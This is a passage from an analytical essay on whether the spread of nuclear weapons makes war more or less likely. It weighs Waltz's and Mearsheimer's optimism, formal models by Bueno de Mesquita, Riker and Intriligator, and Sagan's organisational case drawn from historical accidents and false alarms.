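Scattering warheads in secret places helps meet the first two requirements but makes the third harder, because a dozen trucks are harder to guard than one vault. Waltz thought that states with few weapons could manage this, as the United States, the Soviet Union and China had done when their forces were crude. Scott Sagan disputes this, citing evidence of how military organisations behave.

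Waltz preferred a gradual spread of nuclear weapons to either no spread or a rapid one, because states need time to learn the limits that the weapons put on them. In 1981 he counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and expected that there would someday be "ten or twelve or eighteen". Forty-five years later there are nine. Pakistan and North Korea are the only lasting newcomers on which to test his theory, since South Africa built a few bombs and then gave them up.

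His prediction that new nuclear states would spend less on arms has held up poorly so far. He described a Pakistani bomb as an alternative to a ruinous conventional arms race with India. Pakistan now has about 170 warheads, far more than the ten or twenty he had in mind for a small power, and the two countries fought in 2025 with modern jets, drones and conventional missiles.

### Unstable governments, hostile neighbours and reckless rulers

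Many people feared that nuclear weapons would reach governments too weak to control them. Waltz replied that building a bomb takes years of steady work, which unstable governments seldom manage, and that a faction in a coup or civil war would have no useful target. If a faction did fire a warhead at its rivals, he argued, the result would be a national tragedy, not an international one. Pakistan's history supports only the second argument. Its nuclear programme continued through a coup in 1977, and no faction used a weapon during another coup in 1999, a year after its tests. Waltz's argument about factions covers only deliberate use, but a collapsing state might also lose track of its warheads.

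He answered worries about bitter enemies sharing a border by pointing out that the Soviet Union and China did, and that nuclear weapons had made them careful. The comparison is less comforting than he suggested, since their troops killed one another on that border in 1969. But the fighting stayed small, and talks followed.

Waltz's examples of reckless rulers were Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya. Amin stopped provoking Britain once it seemed British troops might come, and Gaddafi accepted mediation after Egypt bombed a Libyan air base in 1977. Waltz concluded that even violent, erratic rulers are sensitive to the harmful consequences of their actions. But neither man had a nuclear weapon, and both backed down when stronger states could punish them. By Waltz's own account of nuclear weapons, a nuclear-armed Amin would have had less reason to fear British troops. Waltz answered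 that a nuclear Libya would have to be more careful than before, because other states might blame it for an anonymous attack and strike back.

### Are small gains worth fighting for?

Waltz accepted part of the stability-instability paradox. He wrote that nuclear states could safely fight each other over minor stakes, where "the deterrent does not deter". But he didn't expect many such wars, because he reasoned that states have little incentive to fight if large gains are too dangerous to pursue and only small ones are left.

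This overlooks that nuclear weapons can also reduce the expected loss from pursuing a small gain. Suppose that seizing a mountain ridge is worth 2 to the attacker. Without nuclear weapons, there is a 20 percent chance that the victim responds with a full invasion, which would be a loss of 20 for the attacker. The expected value of attacking is then 2 − 4, or −2. If both sides have nuclear weapons, fear might cut the chance of invasion to 2 percent and add a 0.01 percent chance of a nuclear war, with a loss of 1,000. The expected value is now 2 − 0.4 − 0.1, or 1.5, and the attacker goes ahead. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.2 percent, the expected value would fall to −0.4, and the attacker would hold back, as Waltz argues.

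So the disagreement is largely about how much nuclear risk leaders see in a small attack. Pakistan's leaders evidently thought the risk was low enough to accept at Kargil, as did India's when they ordered strikes in 2016, 2019 and 2025. These cases count against Waltz's claim that small gains aren't worth fighting for. They don't refute his claim that nuclear weapons make wars less intense, because each killed far fewer people than the 1971 war.

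### Mearsheimer's selective version

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thought nuclear weapons would bring peace only if the right states had them. In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer (1990) recommended that Germany, but no other new state, acquire them after the Cold War. He thought Europe could be nearly as stable as it had been during the Cold War if the spread of nuclear weapons was managed well, but that any spread was likely to be managed badly.

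When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 1,656 long-range nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer (1993) argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* that it should keep them. He wanted Europe's great powers, among which he counted Germany and Ukraine, to have secure nuclear forces. He wanted its minor powers to have none, because small countries might be unable to protect their weapons and more owners would mean more chances of accident, theft or irrational use. He called reliance on nuclear deterrence a "Faustian bargain", attractive only because the alternative, a reasonable chance of a conventional war between great powers, seemed worse.

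To show that Ukraine's force could survive, Mearsheimer imagined a surprise attack that destroyed all its bombers and 90 percent of its 176 missiles. The 18 missiles left would carry 128 warheads, and if only a tenth of those got through, 13 would hit Russian cities. This calculation assumed that Ukraine could fire the missiles, but Mearsheimer acknowledged that Ukraine guarded them and apparently could not launch them. Russia would have had the strongest reason to attack while Ukraine was taking control. He thought Russia would hold back because it could never be sure that Ukraine had no working weapon. In his reply in the same journal, *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, Steven Miller granted that such arguments were not easy to dismiss.

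History has since tested several of Mearsheimer's forecasts.

| Forecast in 1993 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ukraine will probably keep its weapons, whatever others do | It agreed in 1994 to give them up, and the last left in 1996 |
| Russia and Ukraine are likely to clash, with Crimea one of the disputes | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022 |
| No state will give Ukraine a meaningful security guarantee | It received pledges of respect for its borders, but no promise that anyone would fight for it |
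| Ukraine's army would resist but eventually lose | It drove Russian forces back from Kyiv in 2022 and held most of the country in the years that followed |

### How people use the war in Ukraine

Russia and the other signatories made the pledges in a 1994 memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's "independence, sovereignty and existing borders". Res Publica's *The nuclear message from Russia to the rest of the world* dates the breach to the annexation of Crimea. Many people think the obvious lesson is that disarming was a mistake. ThinkScotland's *Nuclear explosion* (2023), an opinion piece, blames Ukraine's disarmament for the worst war in Europe since 1945 and asks whether events are proving Mearsheimer right. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the expected return from giving up nuclear weapons had fallen. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, mostly agreed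 that nuclear weapons make wars between states less likely, but noted that even Mearsheimer thought their spread could sometimes cause war.

It is less clear whether Ukraine ever had a deterrent to give up. Sinovets and Budjeryn, who used Ukrainian and American archives, found that Ukraine's leaders came to claim the weapons as rightful property, while American officials assumed Ukraine wanted a deterrent against Russia. To get a deterrent, Ukraine would have had to take over the controls, maintain the warheads and defy both Moscow and Washington while its economy was collapsing.

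If Ukraine had managed all that, a working arsenal might well have prevented the attempt to take Kyiv in 2022, which threatened the state's survival. It is less likely to have saved Crimea in 2014. Russia took the peninsula within weeks and with little fighting, and Ukraine would have had to threaten Moscow with nuclear war over a region where many people felt closer to Russia. Waltz thought deterrence did not cover disputed land of this kind.

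Fear of nuclear war with Russia is one reason NATO governments have sent Ukraine weapons but not troops, so the nuclear protection that optimists want for vulnerable states also helps an invader. Yet Russia's arsenal didn't stop Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, from sending troops into Russia's Kursk region in 2024 or attacking Russian bomber bases in 2025. Both attacks were on undisputed Russian territory, where Waltz expected deterrence to be strongest. He would probably reply that neither threatened Russia's survival.

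### Who gets to join

Woods noticed that writers who welcome the spread of nuclear weapons usually leave some countries out. In 1962 Aaron Wildavsky recommended them for Sweden, Switzerland, Australia, Canada and Turkey, but not for states that were "unstable, trigger-happy, in the mood for vendettas". Raymond Aron thought nuclear weapons would benefit Europe and that the great powers had a duty to keep them out of the Middle East. Barry Posen believed they had calmed the break-up of the Soviet Union but would have worsened that of Yugoslavia. Even Gallois wanted a "double-check" system that would let the United States block a reckless launch, which would make each new owner depend on Washington again.

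Woods argues that the optimists are really pessimists about human nature. He compares them to Edmund Burke, the conservative philosopher, who thought human nature so flawed that only a few people were fit to rule and that others should gain power slowly. Woods goes too far. Mearsheimer worried about small European states partly because they might be unable to afford forces that could survive an attack, and Waltz called for a slow spread without listing any states as unfit.

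Woods's evidence damages the policy more than it damages the optimists' view of human nature. If fear of destruction restrains only some governments, someone has to decide which ones and keep the bomb from the rest. In 1994 Doug Bandow, who thought nuclear weapons might deter aggression, singled out North Korea as an unsettling case, and it tested its first bomb in 2006.

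## What changes when two armed states become many

Each state that acquires nuclear weapons enters a relationship with every state that already has them. Treating a world of nine or eighteen nuclear states as many copies of the two-state strike-or-wait game can mislead, for reasons explained by Robert Jervis's work on systems, which *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing* (Monteiro, 2012) discusses. The members of a system are connected, so a change between two of them alters how the others behave, and adding up the pairs does not give the behaviour of the whole.

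### Counting pairs

A group of *n* states contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. Nine states make 36 pairs and eighteen make 153, so doubling the number of nuclear states more than quadruples the number of pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair has a 0.1 percent chance of nuclear war every year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one nuclear war in a year is 3.5 percent with 36 pairs and 14 percent with 153.

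Yearly risks of this size add up quickly. Hellman, who applies engineers' methods of risk analysis to deterrence, notes that even a 1 percent yearly risk would mean worse-than-even odds of avoiding nuclear war over a child's lifetime. At 3.5 percent a year, a nuclear war would be more likely than not within twenty years. The absence of nuclear war so far doesn't rule out a risk this high. There were eight nuclear states after Pakistan's tests in 1998 and nine after North Korea's in 2006. If each pair of them had carried a 0.1 percent risk of nuclear war each year since Pakistan's tests, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 39 percent.

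But the calculation is crude, because most pairs are not rivals. Nobody expects Britain and France to fight a nuclear war. If only six of today's 36 pairs are hostile enough to matter, the yearly risk is 0.6 percent. If nine more states joined and each added one hostile pair, there would be fifteen such pairs and a yearly risk of 1.5 percent. The risk would then grow much more slowly than the number of pairs. However, states with dangerous enemies are the most likely to want a bomb, and the risk between two newly armed, hostile neighbours might be well above 0.1 percent a year.

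The risks are also linked. A nuclear war between Russia and the United States would probably draw in Britain and France, so three of the pairs on the list might produce one large war rather than three. The chance of at least one war is therefore lower than calculated, but the war would be worse. War between one pair can also raise the risk for another. If India had just used much of its arsenal against Pakistan, for example, its border with China might become more dangerous.

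An older tradition held that wars become less frequent and less intense as the number of great powers rises from two to several. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, described this idea as widely accepted. Waltz thought that a world of two great powers was more peaceful, although he welcomed more nuclear states. Deutsch and Singer explicitly set aside radical changes in weapons, so their argument gives little guidance about the spread of nuclear weapons.

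### Kaplan's unit veto

In a 1957 book, the political scientist Morton Kaplan imagined what would happen if every state had such weapons. He called this the "unit veto" system, one of six kinds of international system he described, ranging from a balance among several roughly equal states to a single world state. *Theoretical systems and political realities*, Boulding's review of the book, describes a unit veto system as one in which any state, however small and weak, can destroy any other before being destroyed itself. No such system had ever existed among states, but Boulding thought the Colt revolver, nicknamed the "equalizer", had briefly produced something like it among people in the American West.

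The comparison with revolvers is imperfect because a gunman who drew first could often kill his opponent before the opponent fired. Revolvers therefore rewarded a quick draw, much as vulnerable missiles reward a first strike. A unit veto can keep the peace only if each state has a second-strike force that works against every other state, and the others believe that state would retaliate. A state that gives in to nuclear blackmail has lost its veto even if all its weapons work.

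Mutual assured destruction among nine states requires each to be able to destroy the other eight, which makes 72 separate capabilities. Among eighteen states, it would require 306. Today's nine nuclear states are far from meeting this requirement. Pakistan, for instance, built its arsenal to deter India and could not destroy the United States.

A new nuclear state can be far from having a veto, as France was in the 1960s. Wohlstetter (1968), in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, noted that France had based its first nuclear force at about ten places in the south and southwest. He calculated that the force had no significant chance of surviving an attack by a small number of Soviet rockets, and he expected the next French force, which included missiles in hardened silos, to do little better. In his view, smaller powers were building forces that could survive only the kinds of attack possible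 about ten years earlier.

### Models in which the risk rises and then falls

In the early 1980s, several theorists used formal models to study how the spread of nuclear weapons changes the risk of nuclear war. Woods counts these models as the fourth wave of nuclear optimism, after Gallois, the writers of the 1970s and Waltz.

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, assumed that a conflict between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state may become nuclear, but that one between two nuclear states is unlikely to because each fears retaliation. Under these assumptions, as more states acquire nuclear weapons, the chance of a conflict becoming nuclear first rises and then falls, reaching zero when every state has them.

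Counting unequal pairs, in which only one state has nuclear weapons, shows why. If *k* of the world's *N* states have nuclear weapons, there are *k*(*N* − *k*) unequal pairs. The table applies this formula to the 193 members of the United Nations.

| Nuclear states | Unequal pairs | Nuclear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,656 | 36 |
| 18 | 3,150 | 153 |
| 96 | 9,312 | 4,560 |
| 184 | 1,656 | 16,836 |
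| 193 | 0 | 18,528 |

If every unequal pair were equally dangerous, the risk would keep rising until about half the world's states had nuclear weapons. It would not fall back to its present level until 184 did. The model therefore offers little support for a modest general spread of nuclear weapons, even if its assumptions are right.

The case for selective spread is better. Marisa, a student who surveyed these theories in the mid-1980s, described it as a policy in which nuclear states would help chosen countries obtain weapons, missiles and systems for controlling them. A bomb should do the most good in a state whose only serious enemy already has one, because it removes one imbalance without creating another that matters. Pakistan came close to this in 1998, since India was its main enemy. An Iranian bomb would balance Israel's, but it would also create an imbalance with Saudi Arabia, which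 might then want a bomb too.

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker concluded that the spread of nuclear weapons may be less dangerous than inequality. Woods quotes a bolder claim from the same article, that "proliferation is conducive to world peace". The idea of selective spread has returned in arguments that the United States should accept nuclear weapons in friendly countries. Dalton (2026) objects that supporters rarely deal seriously with the consequences.

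### Berkowitz on how well nuclear states deter each other

Berkowitz (1985) argued in *Proliferation, Deterrence, and the Likelihood of Nuclear War* that there is a logical case both that the spread of nuclear weapons makes nuclear war more likely and that it makes it less likely, and that each claim is probably true some of the time. Which one is true depends mainly on how well nuclear states can deter each other, and this varies with the conditions for stable deterrence.

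The total risk depends heavily on how dangerous a nuclear pair is compared with an unequal pair. If a nuclear pair is half as dangerous, the total risk keeps rising until about 128 states have nuclear weapons, instead of 96. If the two are equally dangerous, the total risk never falls as more states arm. A world in which every state had nuclear weapons would be safer than today's only if a nuclear pair were less than about 9 percent as dangerous as an unequal one.

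Bueno de Mesquita and Riker reported evidence that deterrence between nuclear states works as they assumed. The only wartime use of nuclear weapons, in 1945, was also against a non-nuclear state. But the Cuban missile crisis, which many historians regard as the closest approach to nuclear war since then, was between two nuclear states. It is hard to be confident that a pair of nuclear states is more than ten times safer than a pair in which only one has nuclear weapons, particularly if the newcomers' weapons could not survive a first strike.

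### Intriligator and Brito's restraint from numbers

In *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, Intriligator and Brito (1981) looked at the decision to start a war. According to Marisa's summary, they argued that each new nuclear state restrains the others, because a government planning an attack must consider how one more nuclear state might react and must expect to face more rivals with intact arsenals after the war. They concluded that the spread of nuclear weapons would raise the risk of a pre-emptive strike at first, but that with enough nuclear states the chance of a calculated nuclear war would become very small.

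More nuclear states also mean more governments that could start a nuclear war, so the restraint must be strong enough to offset this. Suppose each of nine states has a 0.1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war in a given year, for a total of about 0.9 percent. If there were eighteen more careful states, each with a 0.06 percent chance, the total would still rise to about 1.1 percent. At 0.04 percent each, it would fall to about 0.7 percent. Doubling the number of nuclear states lowers the total risk only if each becomes less than half as likely to start a war.

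Fifteen years later, in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, Brito and Intriligator (1996) made this point about the whole debate. They wrote that a model must predict how much each state's chance of starting a war changes, and that most models in economics and political science can't do this. They advised caution about the formal debate and thought proliferation probably affects the risk of nuclear war mainly through accidents and other inadvertent acts. That is a large concession, because their earlier result concerned only deliberate war.

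### A third party that provokes a war

If only two states have nuclear weapons, each knows who has attacked it, but if more states have them, an attacker can hope that its victim will blame somebody else. Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party sets off between two others.

Suppose the United States and Russia are in a crisis when a smuggled nuclear bomb destroys an American port. American leaders think Russia is twenty times as likely to be responsible as any one of the other seven nuclear states. If there were only one other suspect, the chance that Russia did it would be 95 percent, but with seven it is 74 percent. Retaliating against Russia immediately would therefore have about a one-in-four chance of hitting the wrong country, but doing nothing would suggest that a state can get away with an anonymous attack.

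Waltz expected the fear of being wrongly blamed to make small nuclear states careful. It may, but anyone trying to provoke a conflict hopes that another state will be wrongly blamed.

Such a plot has several drawbacks. Investigators might trace the bomb's material, and the provoker could suffer from the war it had started. A single explosion would also do little to disarm the victim, who would have reason to wonder why Russia would begin a war that way. A government with a secure second-strike force can wait for an answer, but one that fears losing its few weapons within the hour may not be able to. New and vulnerable nuclear states are therefore the easiest to provoke.

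A third party can also draw others into a war openly. Marisa notes that a security guarantee can work too well and drag the protector into a conflict that a reckless ally caused. An ally with its own bomb could drag the protector in more forcefully. In the 1960s some American strategists worried that France might fire its small nuclear force at the Soviet Union and leave the United States facing Soviet retaliation.

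### Arming against two rivals at once

Two rivals can agree to have equal numbers of weapons, but three states can't each have as many as the other two combined. If A has as many as B and C together, B can have as many as A and C together only if C has none.

The United States has about 3,700 usable warheads, while Russia and China together have about 5,020. To match them, the United States would need about 1,320 more. Russia, with 4,400 warheads, would then face 5,020 American warheads and 515 British and French ones. If Russia built more in response, the United States would need still more to match Russia and China combined. With New START gone, no treaty stops either country from adding these warheads.

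States that care only about surviving an attack can reach a stopping point, but with more missiles each than two states would need. In Schelling's example, a state needs 100 surviving missiles, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. Two equal rivals can manage with 200 each. If there are three equal rivals and each fears a joint attack by the other two, each of a state's missiles could face two incoming missiles. Only a quarter would then survive, so each state needs 400. Adding a third state therefore triples the total, from 400 missiles to 1,200.

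India must plan for both China and Pakistan. If India adds warheads because China is building more, Pakistan can't be sure that India won't aim them at Pakistan. Pakistan may then build more of its own, which gives India another reason to build. China is arming mainly with the United States in mind, so an American decision about missile defence could eventually affect how many warheads Pakistan builds. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, warned that several regional nuclear rivalries at once could become unmanageable in a way that the Cold War was not.

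None of this is inevitable. For decades China made do with a few hundred warheads while the superpowers had thousands. If Waltz is right that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack, a state doesn't need to match its rivals' arsenals. But the governments concerned now seem less willing to rely on so few.

### The three-way duel

If two enemies, A and B, each have a gun with one bullet and never miss, whoever shoots first wins. But if a third armed person, C, is present, A would face C with an empty gun after shooting B, so A does better to hold fire unless C is a friend. This is the second of Intriligator and Brito's reasons for expecting restraint, and it can make three armed rivals safer than two. Soviet leaders were evidently considering how the United States might react in 1969, when they sounded out Washington about attacking China's nuclear sites.

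A large nuclear power, however, can attack a small one without using up its arsenal. If the United States fired ten warheads at each of North Korea's 60, it would still have about 3,100 usable warheads, five times as many as China. Fear of what other nuclear states might do afterward should therefore deter an attack on a near-equal much more than an attack on a small new nuclear state.

The duel turns out differently if the shooting can't be avoided. Suppose three gunmen with unlimited bullets take turns shooting until only one is alive. The worst shot goes first, then the second-best, then the best. The two better shots aim at each other while both are alive, because each is the greatest threat to the other.

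| Gunman | Chance of hitting | Survives if the weakest first aims at the best shot | Survives if the weakest first fires into the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | 100% | 15% | 22% |
| Middling shot | 67% | 54% | 38% |
| Weakest shot | 33% | 31% | 40% |

In a three-way duel, the least accurate gunman does best by deliberately missing and letting the other two fight. He then has the highest chance of survival, while the most accurate has the lowest. A weak nuclear state might likewise gain if two stronger rivals exhausted each other, which gives it a motive to keep them hostile or even to provoke a war between them. But unlike a gunfight, a nuclear war between two large states could harm a third that stayed out of it, by ruining its harvests.

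## Accidents, false alarms and loss of control

Air forces, navies and missile crews handle nuclear weapons, and political leaders know only part of what these groups do. The arguments so far mostly treat a state as a single actor deciding whether to fire. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, built his case against the spread of nuclear weapons on this difference. He developed it in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear accidents, in a 1994 article, and in his chapter of a book-length debate with Waltz.

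### Sagan on organisations

Sagan thinks Waltz wrongly assumes that real states will do what rational states should do. He doesn't claim that the leaders of new nuclear states are foolish. Large organisations can't think through every choice, so they follow routines and often settle for the first acceptable option. Their branches also compete for money and independence. An air force, for example, can serve its own interests while leaving its country less safe.

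Sagan and Waltz agree that stable deterrence requires forces that can survive a first strike and weapons that don't go off by accident or without orders. Sagan adds a third requirement, that neither state attack while the other is still building its arsenal. He argues that armed forces without firm civilian control endanger all three, partly because officers tend to favour preventive war more than civilians do.

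Waltz expected states to protect their weapons because no state wants a vulnerable force. Sagan replies that the armed services may prefer buying more bombers to building concrete shelters for them. In the 1950s the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned to send its bombers to overseas bases in a crisis, although the Soviet Union could easily hit those bases. SAC changed the plan only after civilian analysts from RAND appealed to its superiors. The US Navy's leaders feared losing money for ships, so they resisted missile submarines, which later became the safest part of the arsenal.

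Routines can also reveal a hidden force. Soviet engineers put the same triple fences and wide-curving roads around every silo they meant to keep secret, so American analysts could identify the silos in photographs. In the 1970s the Soviet Navy sent uncoded messages about its submarines through a seabed cable, and marked the cable's location with a no-anchoring sign for fishermen. The Americans tapped the cable and used what they learned to trail the submarines.

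Sagan estimates that China, which tested a bomb in 1964, had no secure second-strike force until the early 1980s. This supports his view that survivable forces take longer to build than Waltz assumed. It also partly supports Waltz, because nobody attacked China in those years, although both superpowers considered doing so.

Sagan's account of accidents draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and events follow so quickly that there is little time to intervene. Nuclear forces fit this description partly because they must be designed to retaliate quickly.

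Extra safety measures can create new dangers. In the 1960s SAC kept a B-52 armed with thermonuclear weapons circling over the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, to check whether a lost signal meant a broken link or a Soviet attack. If a crash had caused a nuclear explosion, the bomb sensors at the base would have falsely indicated an attack. A B-52 on this mission did crash near Thule in 1968. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

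Organisations may also learn little from such events. Senior officers find it easier to blame an operator than to redesign a system, and operators who expect blame have reason to hide mistakes.

### October 1962

Sagan found several examples from the Cuban missile crisis. SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled. Nobody responsible seems to have considered how this might look to Soviet intelligence. In Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so they could launch them without outside authority, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from investigators. On 28 October, American air defence headquarters received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a test tape, and officers discovered the mistake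 only after no explosion occurred.

In the best-known incident, on 27 October, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The United States had told Moscow what such signals meant, but the message apparently never reached the submarine, whose crew were exhausted, overheated and out of contact. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other Soviet veterans have disputed parts of Orlov's story, so it is unclear how close the captain came to firing.

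### The warning errors of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because software for simulating an attack had somehow fed into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Satellites and radars showed no missiles, and officers called off the alert. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

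In a famous story, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to wake the president when he learned that the reported attack was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates the episode to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980, so the story is less certain than the alerts themselves.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false warnings of 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explained that NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. SAC's display showed two missiles, then many more, and bomber crews started their engines.

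Officers soon recognised the mistake because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers made no sense, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. But the procedure was already under way, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. NORAD had no display showing what it was sending to the other posts, and added one afterwards.

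Such alarms were common enough for operators to doubt any one of them. In the 18 months to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, or about 98 a year. If the chance of a real attack was 0.1 percent a year, only about one alarm in 100,000 would have been genuine. But if the chance of an attack within a week rose to 10 percent during a severe crisis, and false alarms continued at about two a week, each alarm would have roughly a 5 percent chance of being genuine. Officers would find such an alarm much harder to dismiss.

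Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June errors had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had checked the machines at every step. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true, because starting a bomber's engines falls far short of ordering an attack, but a nervous rival might notice it.

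### Petrov's alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected an unusual amount of sunlight towards the satellite. A program meant to filter out such reflections failed. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles.

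In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees with popular accounts that credit Petrov with saving the world. Petrov was several levels below anyone who could order a launch, and Podvig says the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If he is right, the system had more protection than these accounts suggest. Still, the autumn of 1983 was a bad time for a false alarm. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that the Soviet Union put aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert in East Germany during a NATO exercise that November.

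Petrov's superiors praised him, then reprimanded him over paperwork. He told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that the faults had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. Sagan expects this kind of response to discourage honest reporting.

### India's missile in 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. India admitted the launch two days later and eventually dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedures.

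Pakistan tracked the missile but didn't retaliate, partly because relations were fairly calm and only one missile had come. If it had come during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistani officers would have had good reason to treat it as an attack. India's long experience with missiles did not prevent the mistake, and its government did not warn Pakistan promptly.

### The always/never problem

Leaders want nuclear weapons that always fire on their order and never fire without it. Measures that help with one aim often hurt the other, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma.

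Suppose an officer carries out a genuine launch order 98 percent of the time and has a 0.1 percent chance of launching without orders during a false alarm. The table shows what happens under different rules if officers act independently.

| Rule | Fires when ordered | Fires without orders in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 98% | 0.1% |
| Either of two officers can fire | 99.96% | 0.2% |
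| Two officers must agree | 96% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two officers to agree reduces reliability only slightly and makes an unauthorised launch a thousand times less likely. But if both officers see the same false display, they may make the same mistake, and the real benefit could be much smaller.

Code locks on nuclear weapons stop a rogue crew from firing, but they also stop a loyal crew if an enemy has killed everyone who can send the code. The Soviet Union dealt with this danger by building Perimeter, a system that let a few officers in a bunker send launch orders if they had lost contact with their leaders and nuclear bombs were exploding.

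A state with submarines hidden at sea can wait before retaliating, so it can keep strict controls on its weapons. A new nuclear state with a few exposed missiles may lose all of them and its leaders within minutes. Locking its warheads away from the missiles prevents accidents but gives an enemy fewer places to hit. If it instead disperses ready weapons and lets local commanders use them, retaliation becomes more certain, but loss of control becomes more likely. A 2022 North Korean law requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system.

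Iraq faced this choice with its chemical and biological weapons in 1991. Saddam Hussein gave commanders authority to fire them at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. One missile unit could treat losing contact with the capital as evidence of such a strike. During the war, American aircraft blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. Iraqi commanders could also have mistaken the explosion for a nuclear attack.

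Sagan gives other reasons to worry about new arsenals. Poor states may build cruder weapons, and UN inspectors thought one Iraqi design might explode if it fell off a desk. Secret programmes escape outside criticism. The superpowers had hours of warning of an attack in the bomber age and about half an hour in the 1960s, while neighbours such as India and Pakistan have had only minutes from the start. Political unrest can also encourage recklessness, as in 1966, when China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across its own territory during the Cultural Revolution.

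Civilian control may be weak too. Benazir Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister in 1990, said the army hadn't consulted her before ordering the assembly of the country's first nuclear weapon that year (Sagan 2001, *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*).

### Waltz's replies

Waltz answered that small forces are simple to guard. This argument has some merit. A state with 100 warheads should have fewer accidents than one with 10,000 unless each of its warheads is more than 100 times as dangerous. Sagan himself wanted the United States and Russia to copy new nuclear states that kept small arsenals disassembled and under civilian control. But this safety may disappear if a government assembles and moves its weapons in a crisis. A small arsenal also does little to prevent false alarms, which depend on the warning system.

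Waltz also argued that new nuclear states have "every incentive" to take care, since an accidental launch could bring retaliation. The Americans had the same incentive in 1962, yet officers in Montana bypassed their own safety rules, evidently because they worried more about being unable to fire. Fear of destruction can make people careless about accidents if they fear a surprise attack more.

Waltz could also point out that the older nuclear states had kept control of even their crude early forces. Thomas Schelling's 1960 essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine helps to explain how, arguing that "accidents do not cause war" but can trigger the decisions that do. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, people had time to check one source of information against another before deciding. New nuclear states with hostile neighbours and poor radars may have neither the time nor a second source.

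In *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, published in The National Interest, the historian Marc Trachtenberg objects that Sagan concedes the heart of Waltz's argument, since Sagan seems to accept the spread of well-managed weapons. Trachtenberg expects even secure, accident-proof arsenals to turn disputes into contests of nerve that reward recklessness. Sagan could answer that he doubts any state can make a large arsenal completely safe. Still, his argument is mainly about how badly states will manage their weapons, so better management would weaken it.

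### What a record without nuclear war can show

At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5 percent a year, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been only about 2 percent, so the absence of nuclear war is strong evidence against a risk that high. At 1 percent a year, the chance would have been 46 percent, and at 0.1 percent, 93 percent. The evidence therefore favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only about two to one. It also comes from a period when most of the weapons belonged to two rich states an ocean apart.

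Optimists see near misses as evidence that safeguards work, while pessimists point to how often those safeguards have been needed. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), called the debate between Sagan and Waltz an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. That is true if the question is whether a disaster will ever happen, but whether nuclear weapons save lives overall also depends on how many other wars they prevent.

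### A break-even calculation

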